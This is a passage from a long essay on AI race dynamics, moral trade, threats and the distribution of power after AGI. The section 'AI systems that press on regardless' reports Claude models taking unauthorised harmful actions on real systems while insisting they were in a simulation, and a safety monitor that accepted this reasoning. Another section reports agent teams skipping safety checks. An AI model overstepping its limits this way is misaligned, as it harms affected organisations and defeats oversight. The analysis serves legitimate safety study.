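Knowing about capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so at *e* = 1 a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. But extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters far more than skimping on safety and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

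Greater capability makes this race safer only if it widens the gaps between teams. If every team improves by the same amount, those gaps don't change, and the teams have just as much reason to skimp on safety.

Secrecy looks good in this model partly because the teams choose once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Both are in danger whenever the leader gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only mutual restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Better knowledge could therefore help if it convinced both firms that the danger was high. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. So openness may be harmful when rivals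 can only use it to decide how much risk to take, but helpful when they can use it to check whether the other is keeping a promise to hold back.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models three companies during the period when AI goes from automating software work to surpassing human experts in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research, chosen to serve the companies' joint interests, extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If each company instead spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no agreement on speed, the chance would still be 54%. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly in response. The 75% is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so these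 figures are better evidence about which policies matter than about how likely a catastrophe is.

People in a laboratory race also cut corners when they know the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a known maximum. Players whose maximum was 90% chose the unsafe move about as often as those whose maximum was 60%, and players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These last two findings come from an exploratory analysis, after the planned tests found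 no effect. The stakes were small and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about people's willingness to endanger others.

### What AI developers are doing

The leading AI companies know about the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development because AI might outpace researchers' ability to understand and control it. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

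On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The same day, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals have similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". As News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains, OpenAI wants common standards so that developers can be cautious without falling behind their rivals.

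The pauses are some evidence against the bleakest models, since both companies delayed without any rule forcing them to. But six weeks is short compared with the 51 extra months in Gan's calculation. The public statements are weaker evidence, because agreeing that everyone should slow down requires little sacrifice until somebody enforces it. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could protect established companies. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan argues that each company therefore still has as much to gain from hurrying as before.

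Governments may face the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. At a 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, another speaker, Liam Patell, replied that those protections can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

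This evidence is all about companies and states that have rivals. If one actor won, or if everyone reached a lasting agreement, nobody would need to cut corners to stay ahead. The race could still affect the long run by causing a catastrophe before it ended, or by giving lasting power to whoever was least careful. The 55-year-old who wants another thousand years could also gamble even without a rival.

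### AI systems that press on regardless

After AGI, powerful actors will do much of their work through AI systems, or may be AI systems themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

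Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish the task. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation. When investigators showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of the model that weren't doing the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the investigators reran parts of the incident with stronger hints, the model admitted more often that it might be doing real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

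So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but didn't when that would have meant giving up. A better forecaster with the same attachment to its task might find better excuses. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, tested on the incident afterwards, also accepted the model's reasoning and would have missed the incident.

In a recreation of the incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause of the original problem, but it has some evidence that extra training in good conduct explains part of the improvement. If so, at least that part came from changing the models' dispositions rather than from making them more capable. The newer models correctly identified the recreation as a simulation before acting, so they could behave better or worse in a real case.

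The assessment is only modest evidence about the long run. The models never pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done, and Anthropic thinks the behavior they did show is unlikely in ordinary use. But the optimistic case assumes that side effects won't cancel the good that people intend, and single-minded workers could cause side effects that do. A ruler with decent aims could do great damage if their workforce treated every warning sign as part of the exercise.

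Teams of AI agents can also be careless when a single agent would not be. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

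With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. With the much older Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Greater capability didn't reliably narrow or widen the gap.

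Much of the trouble in the sepsis task came from agents attending only to their own part. Agents in teams were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage in the sepsis task, and for less of it in the news task.

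Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. This brought most teams back to roughly the level of a single agent, though one model still fell 8 points short in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on artificial tasks, but the remedy is simple enough for anyone running a large AI workforce to try. It works inside a team because the manager can give one member authority over everyone's work. Rival companies and states have no manager, so they would have to agree on who should have that authority.

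## Whether bargaining can secure good outcomes when few aim at them

Rival companies, states and galaxy owners can bargain with each other, even though there may be no authority over them. A minority who wanted what was best could trade with the others, so MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining than about moral convergence.

### Trades between people with different moral views

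*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and she gives little to the poor. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor but eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this without the agreement, and both think the world is better for it. This is a moral trade, an exchange that serves each side's moral aims better than no exchange would.

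People with opposing goals can still gain by trading. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam instead. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side's charity is twice as effective as the opposing one. Each then values the two opposing gifts together at the same level as a $500 gift to their own side, so $2,000 for Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's charity.

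After AGI, such deals could be far larger. In an example from Forethought's essay on convergence, most people would be happy with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies to the utilitarians, giving up almost nothing they cared about. The utilitarians might get this deal even if they started with a small share of the resources, just as a rich collector can buy most of the world's Julius Caesar coins from owners who would rather have the money.

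People can also trade because they want things at different times or have different attitudes to risk. Someone who wants to help people alive today could take resources early and leave later resources to someone more patient. A cautious group could take nearby stars, and a bolder group could take distant galaxies that aliens might already have settled.

A minority could also pay others not to cause harm. In an earlier example, an owner made a billion conscious programs miserable to get 1% more work out of them. Anyone who cared about the programs could offer the owner slightly more than the extra work was worth to stop. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that better ways of making such deals could probably end factory farming, though perhaps not all animal farming.

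Moral trade is rare today, but it happens. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. For example, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Gore got a vote where it might change the result, and Nader still got one towards the 5% he needed for federal funding.

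Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway, which Paul himself may not know. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to find deals that people would have missed. This should deal with secret meat-eating, but it helps less with working out what someone would have done without the deal, especially if people can gain by pretending.

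### Why two linear views gain little from each other

People with modest wants may trade away most of the distant galaxies. The new owners would mostly be people with linear preferences, who would still have to bargain with one another.

They might do this by creating something that serves two moral views at once, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

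Suppose two groups each own half of all resources, and neither values what the other would build alone. Without a deal, each gets 50% of the value it would get from owning everything. If they instead put all their resources into a hybrid that each considers 90% as good as its own ideal, each gets 90%, or 1.8 times as much as without a deal. A hybrid that both consider perfect would double what each gets, which is the most a deal can achieve. If the hybrid is only 60% as good, each gets 1.2 times as much, and below 50% both do better to keep their own halves.

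Tossing a coin for all the resources wouldn't help either if a project's value grows in proportion to its resources, because a 50% chance of all of them is then worth the same as half of them for certain. Ord suggests such a lottery for people who would achieve more by working together but disagree about which project to choose.

The limit of two holds only if each side would otherwise use its half in peace. If they would otherwise waste most of their shares fighting, an agreement could achieve much more. It would restore the 50% each could have had without the fight, and a hybrid might then add more.

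MacAskill doubts that good hybrids between linear views are common. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which experiences are best. A deal between them requires a kind of life that is more than half as good as the ideal by both standards. He guesses that there usually isn't one, because the very best experiences are probably far better than those ranked just below them.

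Similar values can even make a deal harder. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably reach a deal with Claudia more easily than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods.

If the correct moral view is linear, the outcome depends heavily on how many resources its supporters have before they start trading. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists' share of the people with linear preferences might be about ten times their share of the population, because today mostly altruists care about things on a cosmic scale. If 1% of people were altruists, they would then be about 10% of the people competing for distant galaxies. With equal resources and no good hybrids, they might secure about a tenth of the available value. Their share would be smaller if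 great wealth gave many other people linear preferences, and altruists who disagreed with each other would have to divide it further.

### A good that everyone values a little

Forethought's note on moral public goods describes another kind of deal, which could work much better for people with linear preferences. A moral public good is something many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman gave the example of poverty relief. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or somebody else paid.

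Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as societies of happy strangers, and nobody values anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, they will each fill their galaxy with copies of themselves. But if they all agree to create happy strangers instead, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of happy strangers, which they value a thousandth as much. By each person's own standards, the result is a thousand times better.

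The arithmetic is the same as for hybrid goods. If *N* equal owners agree on a good that each values at a fraction *h* of their ideal, each gets *Nh* times what they would get without the deal. They all gain if *h* is more than 1/*N*, which is a half for two owners and a millionth for a million owners.

Forethought's main model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. It extends the earlier model of comforts and self-copies by adding a good that everyone values. The value that each person gets is

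u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is that person's spending on basics, y is their spending on personal projects such as copies of themselves, and g is everybody's total spending on the shared good. Each person cares 5 billion times as much about a dollar of personal projects as about a dollar of the shared good.

As before, a dictator who owns everything spends $400 on basics, because beyond that point personal projects are better value. The dictator spends almost $100 trillion on those projects and nothing on the shared good.

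If the 10 billion people have equal shares and cannot coordinate, each has $10,000 and reasons as the dictator did. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on personal projects, for totals of $4 trillion and $96 trillion.

Now suppose they can make a decision that binds everyone. If each person contributes one more dollar, the shared good gets $10 billion, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each of them. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on personal projects, so they stop funding those projects. They also cut spending on basics to $100 each, the point at which the last dollar spent on basics is worth 0.05. Each person puts the remaining $9,900 towards the shared good, for a total of $99 trillion.

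| Who decides | Basics | Personal projects | Shared good | Value to each decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Coordination almost doubles the value that each person gets and changes what nearly all the money buys, even though nobody has become less selfish. But the result depends on the number of owners. With 4 billion equal owners instead of 10 billion, a dollar from each would be worth only 0.02 to each of them, so they would prefer personal projects and the shared good would get nothing. The switch comes at 5 billion people because each person in the model values a dollar spent on their own projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Forethought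 thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, in which case far fewer people would be enough to make funding the shared good worthwhile.

### Why people might not pay

Everyone in the model gains from the agreement, but each would gain more by letting the others pay. Someone who kept their $10,000 while everybody else contributed would get 260 from their own spending and 495 from the shared good, for a total of 755, compared with 505 if they paid. Withholding their $9,900 contribution would reduce the value of the shared good to them by only about 0.00000005. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and they each get 260 again.

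Governments solve this problem by taxing people. Someone who would never donate $9,900 might vote for a law that took $9,900 from everyone. But taxes also take money from people who don't value the good, and a minority may be unable to get the good it values funded. If only 4 billion of the 10 billion people cared about the shared good, they would want a tax on everyone, but the other 6 billion could vote it down.

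Social pressure can also get people to contribute, but Forethought doubts that it works well in groups larger than hundreds or thousands. Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work instead, but became more sceptical after studying them.

An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, nobody can free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can stop the deal. If 90% is enough, each person may hope the others will reach 90% without them. Forethought modelled 1,000 people who valued a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. When they all decided at once, the contract succeeded about 33% of the time, even though success would bring each signer nine times what they paid.

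Larger groups have more to gain, but each signature is less likely to matter. Suppose 100 million people value the shared good at 0.001% of their own projects. If the contract succeeds, each signer pays $1 and gets something worth $900 to them. But even when the expected number of signatures equals the number required, the chance that any one signature determines whether the contract succeeds is only about 1 in 7,500. Signing is therefore worth about 12 cents on average, while the signer has a roughly even chance of paying $1. This makes people less willing to sign, and in Forethought's model the contract succeeds only 0.001% of the time. If they value the good a hundred times as much, it succeeds 99% of the time.

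Even if signers got a small bonus when the contract failed, people would still be tempted to let others pay for a contract that succeeds. Matching donations would need an outside source of money. Forethought has looked less closely at arrangements with several rounds where people can see who has already paid, so a better voluntary method may exist.

Advanced technology could also let people free-ride by editing their own minds. Someone who expected a deal could make themselves stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to include them, and the others would contribute to something the person used to value. If everybody did this, nobody would be left to contribute. The organisers could announce in advance that the deal would go ahead only if everyone who had ever cared took part. But people might rush to edit their minds before the announcement, so the organisers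 would have to make it quickly.

For these reasons, Forethought currently favours keeping a government, or a fairly small number of governments, with the power to tax. Millions of independent states in space would have the same free-riding problem as millions of individuals.

### When coordination doesn't help

Forethought's conclusion depends on people's preferences. Suppose everyone always spends 5% of their money on shared goods, however much those goods cost, as donors seem to do today. Someone with $10,000 will give $500, whether that brings $500 of the shared good or, through an agreement, $5 trillion. A dictator who controlled all resources and had the same habit would also spend $5 trillion. The shared good gets 5% of all resources in every case, so coordination can't raise that share.

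If spending on oneself and spending on a shared good both have diminishing returns, coordination helps the shared good, but dividing up the wealth may not. Suppose 100 people each value their own spending at its square root, and total spending on the shared good at a tenth of its square root. A dictator with these preferences would give the shared good about 1% of all resources. A hundred people with equal shares who couldn't coordinate would give it only 0.01%, because each would still have urgent uses for their own money. If they could coordinate, they would give it 50%.

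A dictator may even do better than a coordinated group. Suppose each person cares a great deal about their first dollar of personal spending, not at all about any beyond that, and only slightly about the shared good. A dictator with $100 would keep $1 and spend $99 on the shared good. A hundred people with $1 each might prefer to keep their dollars, even if they could make a binding agreement.

People's values must also partly overlap, because people with completely different values would have no shared good to fund, and people with identical values would fund it without a deal. Even when values overlap, people may prefer a narrower good to one that everybody shares. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar for the nation 100 times as much as a dollar for humanity, and a tenth of the world's 10 billion people are compatriots who agree. Working with those billion compatriots is then worth ten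 times as much to the nationalist as working with everyone, so the money will go to the nation.

### What people would be paying for

If almost any level of concern is enough to get a good funded, the values people share may matter more than how selfish they are. The shared good in the model could be a galaxy of flourishing people, but the mathematics doesn't require that. People might instead agree to leave vast regions of space untouched, or to punish wrongdoers far too harshly.

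Suppose that, by the reader's standards, a dollar spent on personal projects does 1% as much good as a dollar spent in the best way. Without coordination, the people in the model achieve about 1% of the available value. If they agree to fund exactly what the reader thinks best, they achieve 99%. If they agree to fund empty nature reserves, which the reader considers worthless, they lose nearly all the good they would have done without the agreement. If they agree to fund something harmful, the future has negative value.

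Forethought doesn't expect harmful agreements to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Ord similarly thinks that moral trade should usually improve the world by the correct moral standards, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. But he notes that a trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it, and could make the world worse on the correct moral view.

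That is reassuring about avoiding disaster, but less so about getting most of the possible value. Human voters might fund societies of happy, human-like minds when some very different mind could flourish a hundred times as much with the same resources. If so, even $99 trillion spent with the best intentions would achieve about 1% of what was possible. It is easier to get people to pay for a shared good, but they still have to identify the few outcomes that would capture most of the value.

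### Cooperating with people nobody can reach

A dictator has nobody on Earth to coordinate with, but some philosophers think there may be partners elsewhere. The universe may extend far beyond what we can ever reach, and distant civilisations may contain decision-makers who think much as we do. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we could cooperate with them without any contact.

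The idea comes from a puzzle about two near-identical people in separate rooms, each of whom can help the other by giving up something small. Neither can affect what the other does, but because they think alike, if one decides to help, that is evidence that the other probably has too. According to evidential decision theory, people should consider this kind of evidence when they choose.

Forethought applies this to the shared good. A dictator's choice between personal projects and the shared good is evidence that similar dictators elsewhere are choosing the same way. The dictator places no value on most of the others' personal projects, but values everything they put into the shared good. Free-riding isn't an option, because a dictator who decides to free-ride should expect the others to do the same.

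Whether this is enough depends on how many of these decision-makers share the dictator's wider values, compared with how many share the dictator's personal aims. The dictator in the model cares 5 billion times as much about the personal aims as about the wider values. If exact copies of the dictator are the only others who share those personal aims, there must be more than 5 billion similar decision-makers for each copy. If the dictator's choice is only 1% as informative about the similar decision-makers as about the copies, there must be more than 500 billion for each copy, which is still a small number if the universe is infinite.

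The proposal assumes a good deal:

- The universe, or a wider multiverse, contains enough suitable partners.
- Powerful people will accept evidential decision theory or something like it. Someone who counts only what their choice causes has no reason to join in.
- People who aren't exact copies, and want different things for themselves, still make closely related choices. Forethought's researchers disagree among themselves about how common this is.
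- People care about what happens in places they can never visit or observe.

Participants who can't talk must also settle on the same compromise. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that unless they all use the same set of weights for one another's values, they will miss improvements that would benefit everyone. Treutlein suggests that a standard rule from bargaining theory might be a natural choice for them all, but leaves several technical and philosophical problems open.

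MacAskill also worries that such different civilisations might all value knowledge, growth and survival because every civilisation needs them, and then come to want these things for their own sake. If only happiness has value in itself, a vast number of civilisations could cooperate perfectly and produce very little happiness.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he would be wary of the proposal even if he could see no flaw in it, because it requires predicting which decision theory people will accept and what they will believe about the cosmos. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject notes that such work isn't currently one of the centre's research priorities.

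### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he does, she spends them on things he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob thinks the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, he could have declined the offer and been no worse off.

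It can be hard to tell a threat from an honest offer. If people start paying farmers to close factory farms, someone could plan the worst possible farm and ask for money not to open it. The planner might claim to have wanted the farm anyway. This is Ord's problem of knowing what people would have done without a deal, but mistakes here do much more harm. Ord expects people to stop offering moral trades if the offers encourage too much bad behaviour. That would remove one incentive to make threats, but people can make threats without waiting for an offer.

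An executed threat is harm that someone inflicts after a victim refuses to give in. Even a few could matter a great deal. Suppose 99% of resources go to the best possible use and 1% to executed threats. If a unit of resources can produce as much bad as good, and bads and goods count equally, the future is worth 98% as much as the best possible one. If bads count ten times as heavily, it is still worth 89% as much. But if bads also take only a tenth of the resources to produce, the harm slightly outweighs all the good.

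Most futures would contain less good to offset the harm from executed threats. If only 10% of resources went to the best use, 1% went to executed threats and the rest did neither good nor harm, weighting harm ten times as heavily as good would bring the total to zero. On views where no amount of good can compensate for extreme suffering, far fewer executed threats would be enough to outweigh the good.

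Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. People who agree on what is good may also be easier to threaten, since one harmful act could upset all of them. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave them worse off overall by their own standards. It could still be bad for someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, who would bear much of the risk and get less of the benefit.

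A law against extortion might help, but everyone powerful enough to break it would have to accept it, and it would have to distinguish threats from honest bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure such a system would be stable. They also say they haven't studied threats in much depth, and that there is little public research because writing about the subject could make threats more likely. MacAskill called extortion "my biggest worry" about relying on trade between many powerful groups.

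### How the verdict varies with the moral view

Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdict on bargaining depends on which moral view is correct and on whether people can prevent threats from being executed. The middle column below is for the case where executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Correct moral view | Mostly-great future with some executed threats? | If people prevent them? |
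|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, bad is subtracted from good first, and bads don't count much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely; the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
| Value is linear, and bads don't count much more | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
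| Value is linear, and bads count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

The views in the upper rows do well without threats because people who hold these views may need only a small share of resources to get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think society should make sure they get that share, since it is so small. They also think it is worth trying to prevent threats even if that takes a lot of resources, because threats could ruin the future on most of the views they consider.

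But society might forbid the trades that matter most. A majority that saw no value in an unfamiliar kind of blissful mind could ban its creation everywhere, even in galaxies nobody else wanted. The timing of a deal could also matter. People who still lack ordinary comforts may get most of what they want from a deal that provides those comforts. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

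Moorhouse and MacAskill published this verdict in August 2025, six months before Forethought's note on moral public goods. The note gives more reason for hope in the linear rows, because people with linear wants might still agree to fund something they all valued slightly. This would produce a mostly-great future only if what they funded were more than half as good as the best use of the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the hybrids people could trade for would often be that good, and a good chosen because billions of people value it slightly is not obviously more likely to be.

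## Who holds the power: one ruler, many people or AI systems

Billions of people acting together may fund a shared good that a single ruler with the same values would ignore, so the future depends on how many people share power as well as on what they want. AI systems may also hold power instead of people.

### One ruler with superintelligent advice

One hope is that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would discover what is best and do it. This hope relies on moral convergence, and if the arguments for the correct moral view could persuade a dictator, they could probably also persuade most of the dictator's subjects, provided the subjects had similar advisers. It is therefore a reason to think that a dictatorship could turn out well, but not a reason to prefer dictatorship to rule by many people.

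If people don't converge on the correct moral view, the best hope may be that a minority holds it and trades with everyone else. Forethought considers minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today. A ruling group of 1,000 people chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. And if a sole ruler had mistaken values, nobody else would have the resources to buy protection for the minds the ruler neglected.

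How much sharing power helps depends on which moral view is correct. Suppose 1% of people hold the correct view. If value is proportional to resources, a 1% chance that one of them rules everything is worth the same as giving them 1% of the resources for certain, so sharing power helps only if people trade. But if a small share of resources is enough for a near-best future, the certain 1% could be worth up to 100 times as much as the 1% chance of ruling everything.

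In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes an argument for a single decision-maker, although he also recommends preventing autocracy. If a future's value is the product of several factors, one mistake can ruin it, so good decisions are worth more when they occur in the same future. Suppose there are five decisions, and the future is worth 1 if all five are right and 0 otherwise. If five groups each make one decision independently, with a 50% chance of being right, all five will be right about 3% of the time. If one ruler makes all five decisions with only a 40% chance of getting each right, but being right about one always means being right about the rest, all five will be right 40% of the time.

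That is a strong condition, since a ruler who is wise about war can still be foolish about animals. If the ruler's mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all five decisions right would be only about 1%. Correlation also has a drawback that the product model leaves out. A ruler whose decisions are either all right or all wrong gets all five wrong 60% of the time, compared with 3% for the separate groups, and a future in which everything goes wrong could be much worse than extinction.

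### The kind of person who seizes power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about people with high levels of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Such people often crave power, and some of these traits may help them get it, so people who seize power aren't a random sample of humanity. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all seem to have had such traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him.

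Even a modest selection effect could matter. If 1% of people have these traits to a dangerous degree and are 20 times as likely as others to seize power, they will make up about 17% of those who do. If they are 100 times as likely, they will make up about half.

Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent rulers to take more risks, ignore warnings about AI and make more threats. A sadist with enough computing power could also cause suffering on a scale that no past tyrant could. They admit that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as arms races and extremism, is fairly weak. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain past atrocities better, and historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. Althaus and Baumann also give examples of people who rose to power in autocratic regimes and governed relatively well, including Mikhail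 Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius.

Screening candidates for these traits would be difficult because a clever candidate can lie on a questionnaire. Many of the psychopaths researchers have studied were also in prison, so the findings may apply poorly to those who avoid getting caught.

The Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2025) adds, more hopefully, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that such people often mistreat others to gain something, and that a ruler with complete security and enormous wealth has less to gain. Having less to gain wouldn't restrain someone who enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge.

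Selection for bad traits might also be weaker if nobody planned a takeover. MacAskill describes how a company or country that built superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government. The system would have to obey someone, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. If the system then did nearly all of the world's work, the board would decide what happened next, including whether to give any power back. Its members would probably be ambitious, but they wouldn't have been selected for their willingness to stage a coup.

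### The case for spreading power

If many people share power, any one person's character matters less, and people with a wider range of moral views can bargain with one another. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) examines whether several other arguments for democracy will still hold in the far future. According to these arguments, democracy improves decisions, encourages governments to provide public goods, makes revolution less likely and allows countries to correct their mistakes. Some of these benefits depend on ordinary people having power beyond their votes. For example, a government with robot soldiers would have less reason to fear a revolution, and so less reason to share power to prevent one.

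The argument that democracy improves decisions has a mathematical version. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 49%, the majority will be wrong just as often. So large electorates do well when ordinary people lean even slightly towards the truth, but very badly when most people share a mistake, as they may about digital minds. If voters all consult the same few AI models, their mistakes won't be independent, and a large electorate will help much less.

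Majorities can also forbid what minorities value. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries ban their distribution, although a minority values them highly and they arguably do little harm to society. Majorities might treat unfamiliar kinds of mind the same way.

Better voting methods might help. MacAskill points out that most democracies ask each voter to choose one candidate, even though researchers have been proposing much better systems for decades. Institutions rarely adopt them because a new system changes who has power. The methods in use when AGI arrives could therefore last a long time, even if AI advisers recommend replacing them.

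Power can also be spread so widely that shared goods go unfunded, so Forethought's note on moral public goods recommends combining broadly shared power with a government that can tax. But such a government would be an attractive target for anyone who wants to rule alone, so the arrangement needs strong protections against a takeover.

People might also lose power gradually, without a coup. In an interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most had little part in the wealth that industry created. Kings kept their titles but lost nearly all their freedom to act. Ordinary people could similarly keep their votes and property while AI systems made most of the important decisions.

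MacAskill thinks that whoever is ahead in the race to AGI should be willing to share power, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This is a good argument for anyone whose wants have diminishing returns. Someone with linear preferences, who values each extra share as much as the last, would value the two options equally, so the argument may not persuade the most ambitious value-optimisers.

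### Would AI rulers be worse than human ones?

Davidson tentatively thinks an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, while developers try to reward AI systems for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He therefore expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

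But the average matters less than the values of the people and AI systems that would actually take over. Davidson is much less certain about the values of future AI systems than about those of humans, so the worst AI systems could be worse than the worst people. For example, suppose people's values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher is better, while those of AI systems have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If both are normally distributed and only those who score below −2 seize power, the people who do so score about −2.4 on average and the AI systems about −3.6. So AI systems can have better values than people on average, even though the ones that seize power have worse values than the people who do.

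Davidson thinks this model is too pessimistic about AI. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on how willing it is to cooperate and obey the law than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values. He also expects AI systems to be less prone to sadism and revenge, and to make fewer disastrous mistakes when dealing with threats. A human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid those mistakes too.

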